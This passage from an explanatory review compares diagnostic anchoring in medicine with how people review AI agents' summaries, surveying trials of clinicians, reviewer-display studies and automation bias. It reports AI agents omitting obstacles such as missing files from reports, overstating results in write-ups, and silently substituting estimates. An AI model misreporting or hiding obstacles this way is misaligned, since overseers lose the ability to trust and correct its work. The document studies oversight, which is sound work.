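Students read 11% faster per word when the finding came early, which Al Essa and colleagues interpret as premature closure. They saved the most time, 16%, on the physical examination, which held much of the evidence for cirrhosis in the lawyer's case. When the finding came late, reading time didn't differ reliably from the time for cases without one. But it was exactly halfway between the times for early-finding and no-finding cases, and the paper reports no direct comparison of early and late findings. This weakens the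 claim that only an early finding shortens reading.

A shorter reading time could also reflect confirmation bias. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have kept looking, but mainly for support for their first idea. They don't report whether the fastest readers were the ones who made the errors.

The instructions may have enlarged the effect. They told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible, because "the first impression is often correct". The students would also have got most of these cases wrong without a misleading finding, since the average score was only 0.27 even then.

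### Evidence from practice

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon looked for the causes of error in 100 real cases found through autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved an injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers read the records and interviewed the physicians where they could.

In seven cases they found nobody at fault. In the other 93 they identified 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and problems with the physician's thinking contributed to 74%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and faulty knowledge was uncommon.

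A typical case involved six factors, so it is hard to say what would have happened if the physician had kept considering other diagnoses. The sample also included only errors, so the study can't show how often physicians stop just as early and are right, as most of the doctors in the simulated emergencies did.

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) avoided this problem by studying ordinary visits regardless of how they ended. They used records of 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had heart failure and had come in short of breath. Heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

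Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of the visits, this note mentioned heart failure as well as the symptom. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician with and without the mention:

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
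| Average time to the test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians tested for an embolism less often and later when the note mentioned heart failure, although these patients were about as likely as the others to turn out to have one. Ly and colleagues conclude that the mention probably delayed some diagnoses. It added little to what physicians could find in the patient's record, since every patient in the study already had a diagnosis of heart failure.

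The result for testing is solid, but the evidence of delayed diagnosis is weaker than the sample size suggests. Only about 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure, and the unadjusted rate of 0.05% implies that about two of them ended with an embolism diagnosis in the emergency department.

Nurses also didn't mention heart failure at random. The patients for whom they mentioned it had more severe heart failure and fewer recorded risk factors for an embolism. The 30-day figures are compatible with a true risk about a fifth lower in this group, but physicians tested these patients a third less often, so lower risk would probably explain only part of the gap. Patients who blamed their symptoms on heart failure may also have told both the nurse and the physician, in which case the physician may have anchored on what the patient said rather than on the note.

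### Receiving a colleague's diagnosis

A patient can arrive with another doctor's conclusion as well as a triage nurse's short note. The doctor who receives that patient is in much the same position as a person who reads an agent's final summary. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of such a conclusion in a randomised trial with a talking mannequin.

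The mannequin simulated a patient having a heart attack. When participants asked why the patient had come, the patient said that a family physician had recommended going to hospital at once. In one version, the physician had said only that it was an emergency. In the second, the physician had suspected a heart attack, which was correct, and in the third, a pulmonary embolism, which was wrong. Everything else about the patient was the same. Participants had four minutes to examine the patient, except that those who heard the wrong diagnosis had five, to give them time to test it.

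| What the family physician suspected | Students who were correct | Physicians who were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis given | 48 of 52 (92%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Heart attack (correct) | 49 of 52 (94%) | not tested |
| Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 14 of 52 (27%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The wrong diagnosis changed what the participants did as well as what they concluded. Physicians who had heard it were more likely to order a blood test for clots and examine the patient's legs. Only 21% of them gave nitroglycerine, a heart drug, compared with 76% of the others. But participants rarely tested the diagnosis in depth. Students asked a median of one question specific to an embolism, and physicians asked three. Those who reached the right diagnosis had asked no more of these questions than those who didn't. The successful students had asked more than the others about the chest pain, particularly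 what it felt like and whether it spread.

Students who heard the correct diagnosis also asked fewer questions than those who heard none (a median of five versus seven). Hearing a colleague's conclusion seems to lead students to ask fewer questions, whether or not the conclusion is right.

Of the 23 physicians who had heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, which would most likely have revealed it. A routine test like this can expose an error even if the person who orders it believes the wrong diagnosis.

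The effect on physicians may be smaller than reported. Meyer and colleagues planned to recruit about 80 physicians but stopped after 44 because the difference was already significant, and trials stopped early for this reason tend to overestimate effects. The trial also used only one scenario, and five minutes is a short time.

Van den Berge and colleagues found a weaker effect with written cases. They gave 38 hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and allowed 75 seconds to agree or disagree. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The residents accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. The paper reports that they accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but its average scores imply about 41%.

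Even the lower figure is high for these cases. In a pilot study, 15 similar participants got 82% of the same four cases right when they had to name the diagnosis themselves, and rejecting a wrong answer should be easier than finding the right one. The residents were no more trusting after four correct suggestions than after none, but in the procedure as described, they were not told whether the earlier suggestions had been correct.

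Two other experiments found no effect on their main measure. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns six referral letters. The interns' average accuracy was 0.46 with no suggested diagnosis, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, and these differences were not significant. The interns did list fewer alternative diagnoses when the letter suggested one, with an average of 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one, compared with 1.85 after none.

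Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced interns reason more analytically and so resist a wrong suggestion better. That explanation fits poorly with the mannequin trial, where the students were also inexperienced but did much worse than the physicians. The format may matter more. A referral letter contains the patient's findings, so an intern reads the evidence against a wrong suggestion without having to look for it, whereas the students with the mannequin learned only what they asked about. But this compares two different experiments, and only 39 interns were in the main analysis.

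Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, had 34 anaesthetic doctors take over the care of a simulated patient whose breathing tube was blocked by mucus. The handover described the patient either as previously healthy or as having poorly controlled asthma, which suggests a different cause for the breathing problem. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, but the simulation stopped 240 seconds after the oxygen level began to fall, so at least half of each group used all the time available. The test was therefore too hard to show whether the handover delayed the diagnosis.

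A handover can also influence a physician's diagnosis even when everything in it is true. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) gave 39 emergency physicians one of two descriptions of the same patient with a likely embolism. One description put the telltale findings first and used textbook terms such as "hemoptysis". The other scattered them through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". The version they read affected whether physicians listed an embolism among their three most likely diagnoses. Among the 32 who did, those given the textbook version were far more likely to put it first. The study was small and had only one usable case, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

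Here the emphasis pointed towards the right answer, but emphasis could also make a wrong answer persuasive. Monick and Zhang suggest that physicians handing over a patient could list several possible diagnoses. An agent could similarly state in its final summary what else might explain its results.

Each of these experiments covers a single handover, so they test how diagnostic momentum could start, but not whether a wrong label gains authority as it is handed over several more times.

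### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why physicians hold on to wrong diagnoses. One side blames mental shortcuts that lead to biases such as anchoring. Graber and colleagues' finding that faulty knowledge was uncommon supports this view. If it is right, physicians should learn to recognise biases in their own thinking. The other side, which includes Geoff Norman, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede, puts more weight on what physicians don't know. In their paper on the experiment with misleading findings, Schmidt, Mamede and their colleagues argue that gaps in knowledge make people susceptible to bias.

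Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, raises a further objection to that experiment. The researchers knew that the finding was misleading, but to a student it was one more fact about the patient. A rational reasoner would also give the alternative diagnosis a higher probability after reading it, so a shift towards the alternative is not evidence of bias.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could produce errors. Suppose the lawyer's other findings make cirrhosis four times as likely as cancer, and the misleading finding is three times as likely if the pain comes from cancer as from cirrhosis. The odds of cirrhosis start at 4 to 1 and, by Bayes' rule, fall to 4 to 3, so cirrhosis is still more likely. A student who knows less about cirrhosis might start with odds of only 2 to 1. The same finding changes these to 2 to 3, so the student diagnoses cancer despite reasoning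 correctly from what they knew.

In this calculation, the order of the findings makes no difference. Norman accepts that a rational reasoner would be no less accurate when the misleading finding came early, but considers the difference in the students' results small, and it was not statistically significant. The argument doesn't directly explain the faster reading. A student who is already fairly sure might sensibly read faster, but would still risk missing the evidence for cirrhosis.

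Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, directly tested the role of knowledge in availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily, for instance after a recent similar case. In eight Brazilian hospitals, 91 residents spent up to two hours comparing diseases that look alike and studying the findings that tell them apart. Half studied causes of chronic diarrhoea and half studied causes of jaundice.

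A week later, each resident read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, which made that diagnosis easy to recall. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled each disease, but all six had other causes. On the three cases that resembled the disease they had just seen, residents who had studied that group of diseases scored 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the others. They also named the recently seen disease half as often as the others did.

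Both groups had done the same exercise with different diseases, so the protection came from knowing about the particular diseases rather than from a general habit of careful thinking. On cases that did not resemble the recent one, however, residents who had studied the diseases in question scored 0.41 and the others scored 0.36, which is not a significant difference. It is strange that more knowledge would clearly help only when there was a bias to resist. The experiment also concerned a diagnosis remembered from another patient, which may work differently from one that a colleague has just suggested.

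Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for the errors in the mannequin trial. Nearly all the students who heard no diagnosis recognised the heart attack, so students at this level had the knowledge they needed. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who made the error had scored no lower on a test of medical knowledge than those who did not. Students who had listed the typical features of heart attack pain in that test were no more likely to ask the patient about them. Norman's argument applies here too, since a family physician's opinion is evidence that deserves some weight. But it would also have been reasonable to ask more than one question to check it.

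The two explanations may apply at different stages. A physician may not ask a question because of an early diagnosis, or may ask it and not know enough to understand the answer. Similarly, an engineer reviewing the git run might have trusted the summary and never looked at step 2, or looked at it without knowing that a blank line can also follow a failed search.

### Judging a case by how it ended

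Much of the evidence that biases cause diagnostic errors comes from people who already knew the diagnosis was wrong. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and choose its causes from a list of ten biases. The physicians chose an average of three, most often anchoring (60.0%) and premature closure (58.5%). These figures show how physicians explain the errors they remember best, but they can't show how often the same thinking leads to a correct diagnosis.

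Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured how much knowing the outcome of a case affects the biases physicians see in it. They gave 37 physicians eight descriptions of how a colleague had worked up a patient and asked which biases were present. The ending implied that the colleague's diagnosis was correct in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was close to chance, ranging from 0.000 to 0.044 for individual biases, where 0 is chance level.

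This is *hindsight bias*, in which knowing an outcome changes how people judge what led to it. It weakens the conclusion that premature closure was the leading cause of the 100 errors in internal medicine, because the reviewers knew that every diagnosis had been wrong. A wrong diagnosis that a physician stopped questioning fits the definition of premature closure almost automatically. The label can still be correct. The mannequin trial, for example, randomly assigned participants to hear the wrong diagnosis, so it could show that hearing it caused errors without anyone judging the participants' reasoning afterwards.

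Hindsight can also bias people who label failed agent runs. Zhao and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other far better than Zwaan's physicians did, but two people who both know that a run failed can agree and still share that bias.

Defining an error as a step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time should help, but the definition is hard to apply when the annotator knows how the run ended. Suppose the git agent's search at step 2 had found the repository. The terminal would have printed the same blank output, the agent would have checked just as little, and the site would have ended up in the right place. An annotator might well not have flagged step 2.

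Restarting an agent from different steps avoids this problem, because it measures the chance of success without relying on anyone's judgment of the reasoning. When researchers used restarts to check a software engineer's labels, the results did not support half of the labels they tested. Researchers could also repeat Zwaan and colleagues' experiment with agents, by showing annotators the same opening steps with either a successful or a failed ending and counting how many more errors they mark when the run fails.

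## What people miss when they review an agent's summary

Reviewers usually begin with the agent's final summary. The agent has already chosen what to include and left out most of the detail, and the reviewer has to judge whether the remaining account is plausible. A false premise can go unnoticed in this process even if no one lies or is careless.

### From the run to the verdict

One task given to people and an agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites for a user, had to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times in a year. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one.

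Once an estimate enters a calculation, it looks like any other number. Suppose the agent guesses that a child's daily ticket costs $5 more than it does. Over four visits, the stated saving is $20 too high, although the arithmetic is correct. A summary that gives only the saving hides the guess, but one that also shows the arithmetic may be more misleading, because the reader can check the sums and find them right. Only three people noticed that the agent had estimated the price, and none of them reached the correct answer.

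The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

An agent can lose information long before it writes its summary. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that each compaction of a long session can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Its coding agent, Codex, now lets the model keep notes that survive compaction. Without such notes, an agent may finish a task with no record of its earlier doubts and so be unable to report them.

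The summary then leaves out dead ends, often for good reason. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and judged that only 25% of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly failed clicks, abandoned searches and pages opened on the way to other pages. But a failed search may be the only sign that the agent had to guess. In the aquarium task, the most useful fact for the reader was that the agent had looked for a youth price and not found it.

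Finally, the reader judges whether the account makes sense. The summary the git agent could have written would have passed this test, because a competent engineer would have taken the same steps in the same order.

### Problems that agents don't report

An agent may fail to notice a problem, or notice it and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) provides evidence of the second kind of omission. In two of OpenAI's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

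OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page titled "Blocker Deception", a name that suggests an intention to mislead. A report that leaves out a missing file is equally misleading whether or not the omission was intentional. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

Telling an agent to list every obstacle can only help with those it has recognised. The git agent treated a blank line as success, so at step 22 it had no obstacle to report. Many of the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied never acknowledged their first mistake, so this instruction would probably not have brought it into the summary.

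Agents can also overstate what they achieved. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported on a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch AI could compare the models' results with the human method's, but someone who read only the write-ups could not.

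*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a similar problem in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab work. Passi and Singh found that agents can rely on assumptions, shortcuts and substitutions that are invisible in the result. Human scientists also leave things out, for example when they write that they "cleaned the data" without explaining which measurements they discarded or why. But they usually follow a method that their colleagues recognise and can challenge, whereas an agent may improvise its procedure.

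Passi and Singh also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. Someone who has approved forty good summaries in a row has little reason to open the full record behind the next one. Their argument is plausible, but the studies below can't test it. Each lasted about an hour, and in the main tests at least half of the results people judged were wrong.

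### Three small studies with one agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two, so there were 28 participants in total.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could follow the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Of 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One person ordering a pizza and side dishes believed the agent's record of adding three items to the basket, which held only two. Another noticed during the aquarium task that the agent wasn't using the official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it". Many participants found the record long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

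The second study therefore tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw finished answers, two thirds of them wrong, and decided whether each was correct.

Reviewers correctly assessed 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked explanation and 15 of 23 with the checklist. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the overall process "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. Others were reassured because the display offered evidence for every criterion they could think of.

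A reasonable plan is some evidence that an agent's answer is correct, since a bad plan would be a good reason to reject the answer. But the agent can still carry out a step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution. This may be why participants did worst with the flowchart.

The comparison between displays is weak, however, because each display came with its own tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers with the checklist (542 seconds on average) than with the flowchart (427 seconds). For some tasks, the researchers decided during the study to also accept "insufficient information" as an answer.

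### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist and assumptions with links to the matching steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers in this interface and four in a version of the usual display. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in the first row below:

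| | Usual display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers report these differences as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread (the standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size. For the time taken to reject a wrong answer, the spread was about 62 seconds:

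g ≈ (230 − 271) / 62 ≈ −0.66

With exact figures and the correction, this becomes −0.65, which usually counts as a medium effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no gain in speed.

Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the usual display to 77% with the new interface (g = 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94). The whole improvement came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer right answers, two with the usual display and none with the new interface. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

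The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was 0.85 standard deviations higher, about the same as their confidence in the right ones.

That result is also uncertain, because it compares 11 judgments with 11 others, some of them by the same people, and its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers had added the marks by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent falsely claimed to have met it.

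Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful improvement in finding errors. A rough calculation shows how large a study would have to be. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong answers that people reject with the old and new displays. The number of judgments of wrong answers needed for each display, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

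The formula gives about 140 judgments per display to detect a rise from 54% to 70%, and the study had 24. The formula assumes the judgments are independent, so having the same people use both displays could change the number needed, but probably not enough to make 24 sufficient.

Everyday reviewers may also find fewer errors than these participants did. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves instead of relying on the display. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in ordinary life.

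### Evidence that people can interact with

*HANSEL* lets people interact with the evidence as well as read it. A language model selects the web pages that the agent relied on, and the program reopens them as live pages. Each page keeps the agent's searches and filters and has the relevant parts highlighted. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in nearby Highland Park. A user can see the wrong location on the page, correct it and get new results without repeating the other steps.

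Fourteen people recruited through a university each worked on eight tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in four of them. They used *HANSEL* for half of the tasks and a conventional display, with the agent's answer and links to its sources, for the other half. Both displays also included the full list of the agent's steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so noticing an error wasn't enough.

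When participants succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with *HANSEL* and 168 seconds with the conventional display. They were also more confident with *HANSEL*, giving an average rating of 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. But when the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in only 19 of 28 cases with *HANSEL* and 17 of 28 without it. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

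This resembles the third study of Magentic-UI, in which people became faster and more confident but did not find more errors. One possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues observed, is that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without checking whether it had carried them out correctly. Others used the highlighted pages to begin their own check.

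The time saved is still useful because a reviewer who checks an answer 38 seconds faster can check more answers or look for something the display left out. But a faster and more confident reviewer may also stop checking sooner.

### A diagram of the agent's work

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement with a program called Trace2Flow. It turns a finished run into a diagram, with boxes for operations and lines showing how data passes between them. A user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents watched replays of runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 with only a chat display.

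However, every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected all of them would have had a perfect score. The diagram may have helped people tell good runs from bad ones, or it may just have made them more suspicious. The study can't distinguish the two without successful runs, for the same reason that a judge model's recall means little without its false-alarm rate.

The benefit also varied with the type of error:

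| Error | Found with chat only | Found with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out one of three required spreadsheets | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews as well as new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

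In the first two rows, the person's written request was wrong and the agent followed it. Participants found 10 of 11 such errors with the diagram and 5 of 12 without it. They found 5 of 12 of the agent's own errors with the diagram and 2 of 11 without it. The agent's own errors are closer to the false premises that cause lock-in, and people missed more than half of them even with the diagram. These numbers are too small for a precise comparison, but they suggest that the overall result overstates how well the diagram would reveal lock-in.

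Participants who compared different sources, such as the original request and the output, judged the run correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who checked only the output did so in 1 of 10. One person accepted a screening of job applicants because there were three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, but one of the evaluations was wrong.

Comparing sources may not have caused the better judgments, because participants chose how to review each run. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to find errors, and someone who has already noticed something odd has more reason to compare.

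### Errors that a display can't show

The fictional place in the CV shows the limits of these displays. The employer wanted a candidate based in Europe, and the agent wrongly decided that the applicant was. Trace2Flow could correctly show that the agent had read the CV, evaluated the applicant and saved the result. To find the error, a reviewer had to question the place name, and half of those who had the diagram didn't.

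In the customer reviews case, the diagram was missing a line between two boxes because the agent had read the existing reviews but hadn't used them to filter out duplicates. Four of six people overlooked this clue. A better display might highlight the missing line, but no layout of the boxes would show that a place is fictional.

Reviewers also find it hard to notice what the agent never looked at. In another of the Magentic-UI tasks, the agent had to find every tuna appetizer on a cooking website, but it often failed to scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section, even though the section's heading was visible. A display based on the pages an agent saw can't show a recipe the agent missed. In the third study, every participant thought the agent's search wasn't thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

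Turning a long record into a short display can introduce further errors. *HANSEL*'s language model missed about one in seven of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, and sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on a page. The model was also instructed to leave out abandoned plans, which makes the display easier to read but can hide the failed search that led an agent to guess.

Missing evidence can alert a reader that an agent didn't look up its answer. One agent had to name the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, and answered from what it called "domain knowledge" without visiting a relevant page. *HANSEL* would have no evidence pages to show for this answer, but in a written summary it could seem well researched.

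None of these displays would reliably have exposed the error in the git run. A flowchart would have shown the agent entering the repository before it wrote the pages. A checklist based on the agent's account would have shown "build the site in the repository" as done. A diagram that let reviewers open each step's output would have helped more, but they would still have had to open the right one and realise that a blank output proved nothing.

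### Physicians who received wrong advice

A medical trial showed a larger effect on human judgment. Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch an AI system's mistakes, but AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI-generated content.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, and could consult their usual reference sources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT, running on the now old GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.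 The others received unaltered recommendations.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

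These averages include the three cases for which both groups received correct advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the 14-point drop across all six corresponds to a drop of about 28 points on the three with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger. But physicians who spotted an error may have come to distrust the correct advice too, in which case some of the difference would come from the unaltered cases.

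The physicians were in a better position than someone who has only an agent's summary, because they could check the advice against the details of each case. They had also trained to look for such errors and could ignore the advice, but the errors still lowered their scores.

### Whether the effect is specific to AI

Qazi and colleagues interpret the result as automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. The trial randomised whether the advice contained errors but not its apparent source, so it shows that bad advice did harm, not that people are especially inclined to trust a machine.

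The mannequin trial supports their objection. A family physician's wrong diagnosis, with no AI involved, reduced the share of correct physicians by 30 percentage points, close to the estimated 28 points for the cases with flawed ChatGPT advice. The two trials used different cases and measured different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the mannequin trial shows that a human source can also do considerable harm.

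To settle the question, researchers would need a control group that received the same wrong advice, word for word, under a colleague's name. It would be best to have four groups, with right or wrong advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a colleague. If A is the average score with advice attributed to ChatGPT and C is the average score with advice attributed to a colleague, the effect specific to AI is

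(A_right − A_wrong) − (C_right − C_wrong)

Suppose wrong advice lowered scores from 85 to 73 when it appeared to come from ChatGPT, and to 75 when it appeared to come from a colleague. Ten of the twelve points lost with ChatGPT would then be the ordinary effect of wrong advice, and the other two would come from attributing the advice to an AI. If this attribution effect were near zero, that would support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

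Comparison with a group without any advice would instead test whether physicians do worse with flawed advice than on their own. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 AI-trained physicians, examined whether access to a language model improves diagnosis. But comparing its scores with those from a separate trial would lose the benefit of random assignment.

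For someone who reviews agents, the dispute mainly affects which remedy to try. If people defer to AI in particular, teaching them about its weaknesses may help, although the physicians in this trial already had such training. If people defer to any confident wrong statement, reviewers need a way to check statements whoever makes them. A human colleague who passes on the agent's summary would then be just as dangerous as the agent, as in diagnostic momentum.

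### Whether reading the summary first matters

No published study appears to isolate the effect of reading an agent's summary before the evidence. Reviewers who miss an error may do so because they read the summary first, or they might have missed it in either order, for example because the evidence is hard to interpret.

None of the studies of agent displays randomised the order in which people read the answer and the evidence. In the second and third studies of Magentic-UI, both were on the same screen. With *HANSEL*, participants went to the evidence immediately after reading the agent's answer in 54 of 56 cases, leaving only two cases for comparison. Every participant in the Trace2Flow study watched a replay of the run before judging it, so there was no other order to compare. Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct, not when physicians read it.

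Experiments in medicine come closer. Al Essa and colleagues varied whether students saw a misleading finding early or late, and found no significant difference in accuracy. But that finding was not a complete account that explained all the others. The mannequin trial shows the effect of hearing a colleague's conclusion, not of hearing it first. Experiments on whether people should give their own judgment before seeing an AI's are also relevant, but in those the AI answers a question rather than reporting on its own work.

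A direct test would use successful runs as well as runs that failed because of a false premise. Two groups of reviewers would get the same summary, the same record of actions and outputs, and the same total time, but one group would read the summary first and the other the record first. Researchers could then compare how well each group told failed runs from successful ones. A third group with only the record would show whether the summary helps at all.

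Reading the agent's record before its summary might not help reviewers. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies struggled to interpret individual pieces of evidence without an overview of what the agent had done.

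## Whether forced reconsideration helps human reviewers

Changing the order in which a reviewer reads is one kind of *forced reconsideration*, meaning any procedure that makes a person or model re-examine a conclusion before it becomes final. Researchers have tried other kinds on people, such as teaching them about biases, telling them to slow down, making them list the evidence for and against each alternative, and making them record a judgement before seeing someone else's. Most of this work comes from medicine, where participants usually diagnosed written cases, so the results may not hold for an engineer reading an agent's run.

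### Teaching people about biases

Courses on bias teach physicians to recognise situations where an error is likely and to apply a rule against it, such as looking for a second fracture after finding the first. Medical educators call these rules *cognitive forcing strategies*. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled trial of such a course. In the trial, 145 senior medical students were given a 90-minute seminar on two errors: stopping at the first diagnosis when there is a second, and choosing a common diagnosis when a rarer one is correct. Another 46 students spent that time studying on their own. Both groups took the same computer-based exam about three weeks later.

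| Result in the exam | With the seminar | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon but correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was significant. The middle row shows that students in both groups often found a second problem that didn't exist, and reviewers could make the same mistake.

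One weakness of the trial is that the researchers assigned students by rotation instead of at random. Students in the first eight rotations got the seminar, and those in the next three didn't. With only 46 students in the comparison group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The effect of a single seminar may also fade in three weeks. But in an earlier pilot, Sherbino, Yip and colleagues tested 47 of their 56 students immediately after the training and still found that students applied the strategies poorly.

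Other courses have had mixed results. Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases about childhood bipolar disorder. They also describe a workshop that didn't make family medicine residents any better at recognising their own risk of bias with real patients. A rule against a bias helps only if people notice they need it, and someone who has accepted a false premise usually feels they are just reading the evidence. Training physicians to evaluate a model's output also didn't stop ChatGPT's flawed advice from misleading them.

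### Telling people to slow down

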